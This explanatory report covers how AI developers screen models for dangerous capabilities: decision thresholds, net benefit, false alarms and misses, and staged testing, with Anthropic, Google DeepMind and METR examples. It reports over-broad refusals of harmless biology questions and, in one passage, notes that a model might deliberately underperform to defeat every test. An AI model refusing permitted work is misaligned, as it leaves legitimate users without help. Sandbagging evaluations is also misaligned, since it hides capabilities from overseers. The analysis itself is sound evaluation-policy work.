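The action threshold applies to one model at a time. To compare whole policies, such as testing every model or adding safeguards to all of them, a developer can use net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines it as

net benefit = p × sensitivity − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × w

Here p is the prevalence and w is the odds at the action threshold, which equal 1/L. The first term counts correct flags, and the second counts false alarms, each weighted by how bad it is compared with a miss. A net benefit of 81 per 1,000 models means the policy does as much good as catching 81 capable models with no false alarms.

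Flagging no models has a net benefit of zero. Flagging all of them amounts to a test with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. The table compares both with the 90/90 test, per 1,000 models:

| Cost ratio | Prevalence | Flag none | Flag all | Use the test | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.1% | 0 | −98.9 | −9.1 | Flag none |
| **10** | 1% | 0 | −89 | −0.9 | Flag none |
| **10** | 10% | 0 | 10 | 81 | Use the test |
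| **10** | 50% | 0 | 450 | 445 | Flag all |
| **1,000** | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | Use the test |
| **1,000** | 1% | 0 | 9.0 | 8.9 | Flag all |
| **1,000** | 10% | 0 | 99.1 | 89.9 | Flag all |
| **1,000** | 50% | 0 | 499.5 | 450.0 | Flag all |

Using the same test is the best policy in only two of the eight rows. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the test is useful when the capability is very rare. It is harmful when the capability is common, because clearing one capable model in ten then does more damage than all the false alarms the test avoids.

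Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of action thresholds, so people can compare policies without first agreeing on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the 90/90 test beats both flagging every model and flagging none if a miss is between 11 and 891 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who put the ratio at 50 and 500 should therefore both use the test. People need to settle such a disagreement only if one of their ratios falls outside that range.

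### What a false alarm costs

The most exact figures concern misuse classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next version was no weaker, but it added only about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the conference paper on the newer version, reports that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of attempts drew out answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

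Those classifiers had a narrow target, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction. Broader safeguards disrupt legitimate use much more. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

How large the burden of false alarms looks depends on what is counted. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of all sessions, including those unrelated to biology. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the weaker model took over on about 8% of tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small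 anonymous test on seconds0.pages.dev, the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of 15 virology questions, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The average across all sessions would have been a very poor estimate of how often a biology teacher's questions would be blocked.

These figures come from a correctly flagged model, since Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. They still show the drawbacks the same safeguards would have on a falsely flagged model.

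Some of that disruption was temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their research. It planned to give them access through a vetting scheme. Its current guidance for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 describes the safeguards as a work in progress, and Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives further.

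Researchers can also switch to another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples, but four leading open-weight models answered it. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from two of them at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This suggests that a false alarm can drive legitimate users to models with weaker safeguards, though one harmless question is no evidence that open models would match Fable 5 on dangerous work.

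Delay is another drawback. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Users also lost all access for almost three weeks that summer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for all of them until July 1.

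In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could do everything that the reported method had got Fable 5 to do. If those results are right, the alarm was false in the sense that the method added no danger, though Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so the alarm continued to disrupt the work of security staff and programmers after access returned.

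The hardest harm to measure from false alarms is the loss of trust in later ones. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that once people stop trusting the science behind a warning, they act as if it carried no information, and each group falls back on its own view of how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose two people both start with a 1% prior. One considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm and the other 50 times, so their action thresholds are 0.5% and 2%. If both trust the 90/90 test, they agree whatever it shows, because a flag puts the probability above both thresholds and a clear result puts it below both. If neither trusts the test, the first wants safeguards and the second does not, whatever the result. A developer that raises many careless alarms may cause this loss of trust, which should be counted among the harms of a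 false alarm.

### What a miss costs

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with such broad safeguards because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases show that people do bring worrying work to AI models, but they don't show how much harm safeguards prevent by blocking it, because the same research can have legitimate uses.

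Forecasts give a rough idea of the scale. In the study by Parry and colleagues described earlier, the forecast probability of an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose by 0.5 percentage points when forecasters imagined a laboratory trial in which AI models greatly helped novices. If the models caused the whole increase, they would add about 500 expected deaths a year for an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, and more for a larger one.

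That is a weak basis for estimating the harm from missing one particular model. The forecast covers every model in the world, and an attacker refused by one might use another. The forecasters may also have treated the imagined trial as a sign of wider progress in biology. But the calculation uses the smallest outbreak that would count, and the worst outbreaks could kill far more people.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that helps an attacker cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. Yet the trials they recommend have a 5% chance of a false positive and at most a 5% chance of missing the smallest worrying effect. If a model has a 20% prior probability of having that effect, equal error rates are right only when a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is much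 worse, the trial should accept more false positives.

### How a cheaper safeguard changes the answer

The cost ratio is partly a fact about the danger and partly a fact about the safeguard. Let H be the harm that a capable model would cause without the safeguard, e the share of it that the safeguard prevents, and C the safeguard's cost, which is assumed to be the same whether or not the model is dangerous. Then F = C and M = eH − C, and the action threshold simplifies to

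F / (F + M) = C / (eH)

A safeguard is therefore worth applying when the probability of the capability is above the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it would prevent.

Take the forecasters' increase of 0.5 percentage points and a damage of $1 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Suppose that one capable model without safeguards would account for a tenth of this, and that safeguards would prevent half of its share. The harm prevented, eH, is then $250 million a year. For a model with a 1% prior and the 90/90 test, the decision depends on what the safeguard costs:

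| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Cost ratio | Action threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$25 million** | 9 | 10% | Leave it off, even after a flag |
| **$1 million** | 249 | 0.4% | Add it after a flag |
| **$250,000** | 999 | 0.1% | Add it whatever the test shows |

The model, the test and the danger are the same in every row. The dollar figures are invented, except for the forecast, but prices do change this much. Anthropic's computing overhead fell about 24-fold between the two versions of its classifier, nearly as much as the price falls from the first row to the second. Its wrongful refusals fell only about eightfold. If those refusals account for most of the safeguard's price, the price in the first row would fall to about $3.3 million and the threshold to 1.3%, which would still be low enough for a flag to justify the safeguard.

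A less burdensome safeguard may also be less effective. If a narrower classifier imposes 85% less burden but prevents 90% of the harm instead of 95%, the threshold still falls by 84%, so the narrower classifier would be justified for far more models. For a model that is very likely to be dangerous, preventing the extra 5% of harm could still be worth the greater burden. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, so e is close to zero and even a classifier that imposes little burden may not be justified. The remaining choice is whether to publish at all, and a false alarm that prevents publication burdens legitimate users much more than one that adds a classifier.

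### Stop, go, or wait and monitor

Political arguments about the harm from false alarms and misses often set the precautionary principle against the innovation principle. The precautionary principle is that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The innovation principle is that regulators should take full account of how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that moderate versions of the two are compatible, because both require regulators to count the harm from wrongly stopping an innovation as well as the harm from wrongly allowing it.

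Kaivanto's argument uses signal detection theory, the source of the best-cutoff formula in the previous section. The regulator has imperfect evidence about whether an innovation is harmful and intervenes if that evidence exceeds a chosen cutoff. If the expected loss from a miss is overwhelming, the best cutoff is so low that practically any evidence would lead to intervention, so the regulator should stop the innovation now rather than wait for more. If the expected loss from a false alarm is overwhelming, the best cutoff is so high that practically no evidence would lead to intervention, and the regulator should let the innovation go ahead. Between these extremes the evidence can change the decision, and he recommends waiting and monitoring.

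How extreme the costs must be depends on d′, which measures how well the evidence separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Kaivanto counts a policy as "stop" or "go" when it comes within a small distance of the corresponding corner of the ROC curve. With the distance of 0.004 that he uses as an illustration, and bell curves of equal width, the limits are:

| d′ | Stop if the ratio is below | Go if the ratio is above |
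|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1/1,500 | 1,500 |
| **1** | 1/23 | 23 |
| **0.5** | 1/4.3 | 4.3 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 |

The ratio here is the expected loss from a false alarm divided by the expected loss from a miss, or [(1 − p) × F] / (p × M). With a 1% prior and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it is about 1/10. A regulator with reasonably good evidence (a d′ of 1 or 2) should then wait and monitor, while one with poor evidence (a d′ of 0.5) should stop the innovation, even though the danger and the losses are the same. Better tests therefore help both camps, because they widen the range in which neither an outright ban nor an unconditional release makes sense.

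The middle range also explains the appeal of regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. These limits cap the harm from a mistake in either direction while the regulator learns more about the product and its costs.

Kaivanto doubts that this can work for general-purpose AI models. The costs have to be estimated for a specific intervention and a specific set of uses, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. Careless users may misapply it, criminals may exploit it or hijack other people's accounts, and copies may run on private computers in other countries. Nobody can list all the consequences of wrongly allowing or stopping such a model, so the cost ratio cannot be identified.

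This is a serious objection to calculating whether a model as a whole should exist. It applies less to the narrower decisions that developers usually face. Whether to add a biology classifier to Fable 5 depends on the classifier's drawbacks and the harm it would prevent, and some of these drawbacks can be measured. The developer does not need an exact ratio, only a range narrow enough to settle the decision. Limiting a model to vetted users works a little like a sandbox, because it reduces the number of possible uses. But the value of the research that a safeguard discourages remains largely unknown, and so does the harm from attacks nobody has thought of.

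### Precaution, innovation and harms beyond price

The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards within two months, but no one can recall published weights or reverse an epidemic. Waiting preserves the option to decide later with better evidence, and Kaivanto counts losing that option as part of the harm of a miss. An epidemic could also kill people who do not profit from the model.

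This argument supports safeguards that a developer can adjust as it learns more. It does not support the most extreme version of the principle, which would forbid an activity until scientists show that it will do no damage. That standard is stricter than the proof required for a criminal conviction, and no number of clean test results could meet it.

Precautions can also create new dangers. When countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some added to global warming. A misuse classifier that stops security staff from finding flaws could leave those flaws open to attackers. Kaivanto counts such side effects among the harms of intervening, whether or not the flag was right, which raises the action threshold.

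Supporters of the innovation principle can reply that false alarms do damage every day, while the catastrophes that screening is meant to prevent may never happen. Fable 5 still blocked toxicology, among other subjects, after its update, yet scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. If other models offer the same help, restricting one of them sacrifices such research for very little protection. Kaivanto quotes advocates who would allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later.

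They are right that these losses belong in the calculation, and that a safeguard is worth little when attackers have an equally capable alternative. Dealing with problems later is also sensible when the harm is small or reversible. That approach fails for an epidemic, where the first clear proof of danger might be the outbreak itself, and where a probability well below 1% can justify a safeguard that causes only small losses.

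Some people refuse to weigh misses against false alarms at all because they believe that certain harms should never be traded for benefits. Psychologists call such commitments protected values. In their view, assigning relative weights to the two errors means balancing the lives of people who never agreed to the risk against the convenience of people who benefit from it. They also argue that if a large enough benefit can justify risking mass death, a company can always claim a benefit that large.

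Someone who refuses to put a number on the harm of a miss still has to choose how to weigh it against false alarms. If a miss is infinitely bad, the action threshold is zero, so every model with any chance of being dangerous needs every possible safeguard. Since no safeguard is perfect, no developer could release anything. An opponent could also treat the deaths of patients who get a new medicine too late as infinitely bad, and two infinite losses have no defined ratio. For this reason Kaivanto limits his account to finite losses, though he concedes that rival interest groups will dispute the figures.

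A fixed limit on risk preserves part of what people with protected values want. Koessler and colleagues give British nuclear power as one example. There, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Above the upper limit, no amount of cheap electricity makes the risk acceptable. Someone still has to choose the limit by weighing harms against benefits, allowing for uncertainty about both, and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have set clear limits of this kind, and they consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them.

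## Screening in stages, with several tests and with repeated tests

A flag too weak to justify safeguards can still justify running a better test. The usual remedy for a low positive predictive value is to screen every model with a cheap, sensitive test and give an expensive, specific one only to the models the first test flags.

### A cheap test, then a costly one

Among 1,000 models at 1% prevalence, the 90/90 test flags 9 of the 10 capable models and 99 of the 990 others. Suppose the developer gives these 108 models another 90/90 test, whose errors are independent of the first test's. On average, the second test flags 8.1 of the 9 capable models and 9.9 of the 99 others. The probability that a model flagged twice has the capability is 8.1/18, or 45%, up from 8.3% after one flag. The odds that a model has the capability start at 1 to 99, and each flag multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 99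 and then 81 to 99.

The gain comes with more misses, because a capable model now has to trigger both tests. Sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and requiring a third flag would lower it to 73%.

The cheap test should be very sensitive, because models it clears never get the costly test. Suppose the cheap test has 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the costly test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The cheap test flags 307 of the 1,000 models, and the costly test confirms about 12 of those, of which 9, or three quarters, are correct. Overall sensitivity is 88%. Reversing the order would produce the same error rates, but all 1,000 models would need the costly test. If that test cost 100 times as much as the cheap one, the reverse order would be about three times as expensive.

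If one 90/90 test flags a model and another clears it, the probability that the model has the capability returns to the initial 1%, because the flag multiplies the odds by 9 and the clear result divides them by 9. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the action threshold is 0.1%, so the developer should keep safeguards on the model. At this prior, a second test after a flag can change the decision only if a miss is between about 1.2 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

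### When any flag counts

A developer that fears misses more than false alarms can give every model several tests and act if any of them raises a flag. The table compares this rule with others, using independent 90/90 tests at 1% prevalence:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | A flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One test** | 90% | 90% | 8.3% |
| **Two tests, both must flag** | 81% | 99% | 45% |
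| **Two tests, either can flag** | 99% | 81% | 5.0% |
| **Three tests, at least two must flag** | 97% | 97% | 26% |

Requiring two flags out of three improves both sensitivity and specificity, but the developer has to run at least two tests on every model.

False alarms add up quickly when one positive test is enough to flag a model. With five independent tests, each with 95% specificity, a harmless model has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being flagged at least once. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to further testing.

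METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, uses the any-flag rule in this way. The developer starts with low-cost benchmarks. Some measure general ability, such as mathematics and programming, and others are closer to the hazards, such as questions on laboratory protocols or a search for software flaws. The developer sets a threshold score for each benchmark, and the template recommends setting the hazard thresholds significantly below the results of human experts and leading models. A model that reaches any threshold needs a fuller evaluation, as does a model specially trained on biological or chemical data.

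In the fuller evaluation, the developer looks for tasks that a dangerous model could almost certainly do but that this model cannot, even after a serious effort to elicit the ability. The suggested tests include uplift trials on safe tasks.

The template lists eight benchmarks as examples. If each had 95% specificity and their errors were independent, 34% of harmless models would be flagged by at least one and go on to the fuller evaluation. The template's reference results are also out of date, because they come largely from 2024 models. A developer that used them now would probably send nearly every new general-purpose model to the fuller evaluation, so the benchmarks would save almost no work.

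### Correcting for many capabilities

If five tests cover five different capabilities, the 23% is the chance that a model with none of them gets at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to reduce this chance, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. A developer that wants to keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% therefore allows each of the five tests a 1% chance.

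The Simes correction is less strict. The developer calculates how probable each result would be if the model were harmless, and ranks the results from least to most probable. It compares the least probable with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. If any result is at or below its limit, the developer concludes that the model has at least one of the capabilities, but cannot tell which.

A strict correction can hide real dangers because each test then needs a higher cutoff. In the bell-curve example from earlier, where the average scores of capable and harmless models are two standard deviations apart, a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches 64% of capable models. The correction affects it as follows:

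| Capabilities tested | False alarm rate allowed per test | Capable models caught |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5% | 64% |
| **5** | 1% | 37% |
| **20** | 0.25% | 21% |

With a Bonferroni correction, a developer that tested for 19 other capabilities would become much more likely to miss a biological one, even though neither the model nor the biology test had changed. The best cutoff depends on how common the capability is and how bad each error would be. If each flag triggers its own safeguard, neither of these depends on how many other tests the developer runs, so the formula for the best cutoff doesn't support the correction. Bonferroni suits research in which a false discovery is the main worry.

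Testing in stages can limit false alarms while missing fewer capable models than a stricter single test would. If two independent tests from the bell-curve example each have 90% specificity, both will flag 1% of harmless models and 58% of capable ones. A single test strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless models catches 37% of capable ones.

The corrections have the opposite effect in the method of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi. The method limits the chance of wrongly clearing a model, so a stricter correction makes a model harder to clear. With a Bonferroni correction for five capabilities, the number of failed attempts needed to show a success rate below 1% rises from 299 to 459 for each capability. This requires more testing but doesn't make a capability more likely to be missed. A developer that releases a model only if all five tests clear it doesn't need the correction, because a model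 with even one of the capabilities would pass all five at most 5% of the time.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

The results in these examples depend largely on the tests being independent, and tests of AI models often are not. Two sets of virology questions may both reward memorised text, so a model that triggers a false alarm on one will probably do so on the other. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would then overstate the evidence.

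The correct method is to multiply the likelihood ratio of the first flag by the ratio of the second flag among models that the first test has already flagged. Suppose that both tests are 90/90 tests and that the second flags 90% of capable models whatever the first shows. What the second flag adds depends on how many of the first test's false alarms it repeats:

| False alarms that the second test repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Probability after both flags |
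|---|---|---|
| **10% (independent)** | 9 | 45% |
| **30%** | 3 | 21% |
| **50%** | 1.8 | 14% |
| **90%** | 1 | 8.3% |

In the last row, the second test still has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity across all models, but its flag adds no information. A developer can estimate the overlap by running both tests on models it knows are harmless. This takes many models, because only those the first test falsely flags are informative.

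Shared misses weaken the any-flag rule in the same way. Two independent 90/90 tests together miss 1% of capable models. If the second test misses 80% of the models that the first missed, perhaps because both tests lack a tool those models need, together they miss 8%.

Deliberate underperformance could defeat every test at once, since a model that recognises one evaluation may recognise the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

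It is better to drop a test that duplicates another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) says the company retired its other cyber tests because they "add little signal" beyond its main benchmark.

### The Gemini alerts

That benchmark has two sets of challenges, which Google DeepMind used as two stages. The older set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, that each test a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known software flaw. The newer set has 13 challenges that are more realistic. In these, the model has to carry out a whole attack, for example by scouting a network, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network from inside and then breaking in further.

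| Model | Hard single-skill challenges solved | Whole attacks completed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 models** | 6 of 12 | Not given | Alert, below the critical level |
| **Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025)** | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Alert, below the critical level |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026)** | Not given | Not given | Alert, below the critical level |

Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule raises sensitivity, and a real success is hard to dismiss as luck. But each extra attempt gives the model another chance to find an unintended shortcut. Gemini 3 Pro found shortcuts on two of its 11 solved challenges. After reading the records, the company's experts decided that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them.

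The failure on all 13 whole attacks is useful evidence because a model that had merely memorised common exploits would probably do well on the older challenges and badly on this newer set. But the result is better evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not attack alone than that it could not help an attacker. The critical level concerns help that leads to additional severe harm, and a model that completed every step but one would score zero while still saving a skilled attacker a lot of work. The results from the newer set were also preliminary.

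Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold. The company tested it further with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. With Deep Think, the model did considerably worse once the testers allowed for cost, and was no more capable even with a large budget. The company again concluded that the model was below the critical level, but the card gives no cyber scores. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes this lack of detail.

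Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold. Once a developer expects an alert from every new flagship model, the alert has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the decision depends almost entirely on the second stage. Google DeepMind had built the harder challenges because it expected the older ones to become inadequate. It also kept its cyber safeguards for both Gemini 3 models, which is sensible if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), by July 2026 Google was shipping Gemini 3.6 Flash with enhanced safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

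### Successive versions of one model

Frequent releases also produce more false alarms. A developer that tests ten harmless versions a year with a 10% false alarm rate has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. If the versions are so similar that they all get the same result, the chance is 10%, and a false alarm would flag all ten.

Misses can persist across versions too, and they become more dangerous as ability rises. Suppose that each new version has a 5% chance of gaining a dangerous capability if the previous one lacked it, and that later versions keep it. A test with 90% sensitivity and no false alarms clears ten versions in a row. If its misses are independent, the probability that the tenth version has the capability is about 0.6%, because the test would probably have caught the capability in an earlier version if it had appeared there. If the 90%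 instead means that there is a 10% chance of a blind spot that hides the capability in every version, the probability is 6.3%, about ten times as high.

Developers save work by letting one evaluation cover several versions. For its frontier safety assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, the model card for a low-cost model, refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusing an evaluation avoids repeating false alarms on similar models, but any miss in the original carries over. Google DeepMind also lets a result below an alert threshold cover every model it develops before the next regular round of tests. This relies on a forecast that those models won't have the dangerous capability, which repeating the same test on the current model can't confirm.

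METR's template sets two triggers for a new evaluation. The first is training a model with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation. The second trigger is six months passing, because better tools and prompts can make an old model more capable. Repeating a test at these points would not remove its blind spots, so the developer would also have to change the test.

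### Whether a developer can confirm its own result

The developer usually runs the second stage, and it gains from a clear result because it can release the model sooner or with fewer restrictions. This incentive weakens the evidence from clear results much more than the evidence from flags. Suppose that the second stage would otherwise be an independent 90/90 test, but the developer's reviewers dismiss half of its flags, whether right or wrong. The second stage then flags 45% of capable models and 5% of harmless ones. A remaining flag still has a likelihood ratio of 9. A clear result has a ratio of 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, and lowers the probability of the capability from 8.3% to 5.0% instead of 1%.

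A confirmed flag is therefore credible even from a developer with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, even though that result brought new restrictions on its own work. Google DeepMind's negative results for the Gemini 3 models are weaker evidence, because the company's own experts made the final decision and the same outside contractor had helped build both sets of challenges, so the two stages might share weaknesses.

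The developer is well placed to run the tests because it has the fullest access to the model, knows best how to elicit its abilities, and would suffer if it released a dangerous model by mistake. Even so, a clear result from the developer is not an independent confirmation.

Developers can bring in outside evaluators. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used specialist groups that chose their own methods. In cybersecurity, the groups found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones. The company judged these findings consistent with its own. This outside testing is a useful check, though the company chose the groups, did not name them and made the final decision itself. Outsiders have more power under METR's template, in which a third party reviews the evaluation report, can ask for more information and shares in the final decision about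 which capabilities the developer can rule out. An outside organisation also audits compliance every year.

Outside evaluators remove the conflict of interest only if they do not depend on the developer's approval. Even then, they would probably miss the same dangerous models as the developer if they ran the same questions with the same tools.

Developers can also set the criteria in advance. METR's template has the developer publish two kinds of score for each dangerous capability. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the lower one lacks the capability. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. A model that scores between the two needs closer study, and everyone knows before the test what each result will mean. By contrast, the cyber section of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro does not specify what score on the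 whole-attack challenges would have put the model at the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's biology alert. The company at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework on September 22, 2025. Under that version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biology alert, although it did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test.

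Google DeepMind says the new framework measures the additional harm to expect in the real world, while the old one concentrated on ability in isolation. That is a reasonable basis for the change, since a capable model may add little danger. The company also kept its biology safeguards despite the change. But when a criterion changes after an alert, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new one is better or just more convenient. Applying both criteria to the next few models would show which alerts had disappeared because of the change.

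Outside evaluators have too little time to check every result thoroughly. They would do the most good by focusing on models that a developer has flagged and now intends to clear, using a different kind of test from the developer's own.
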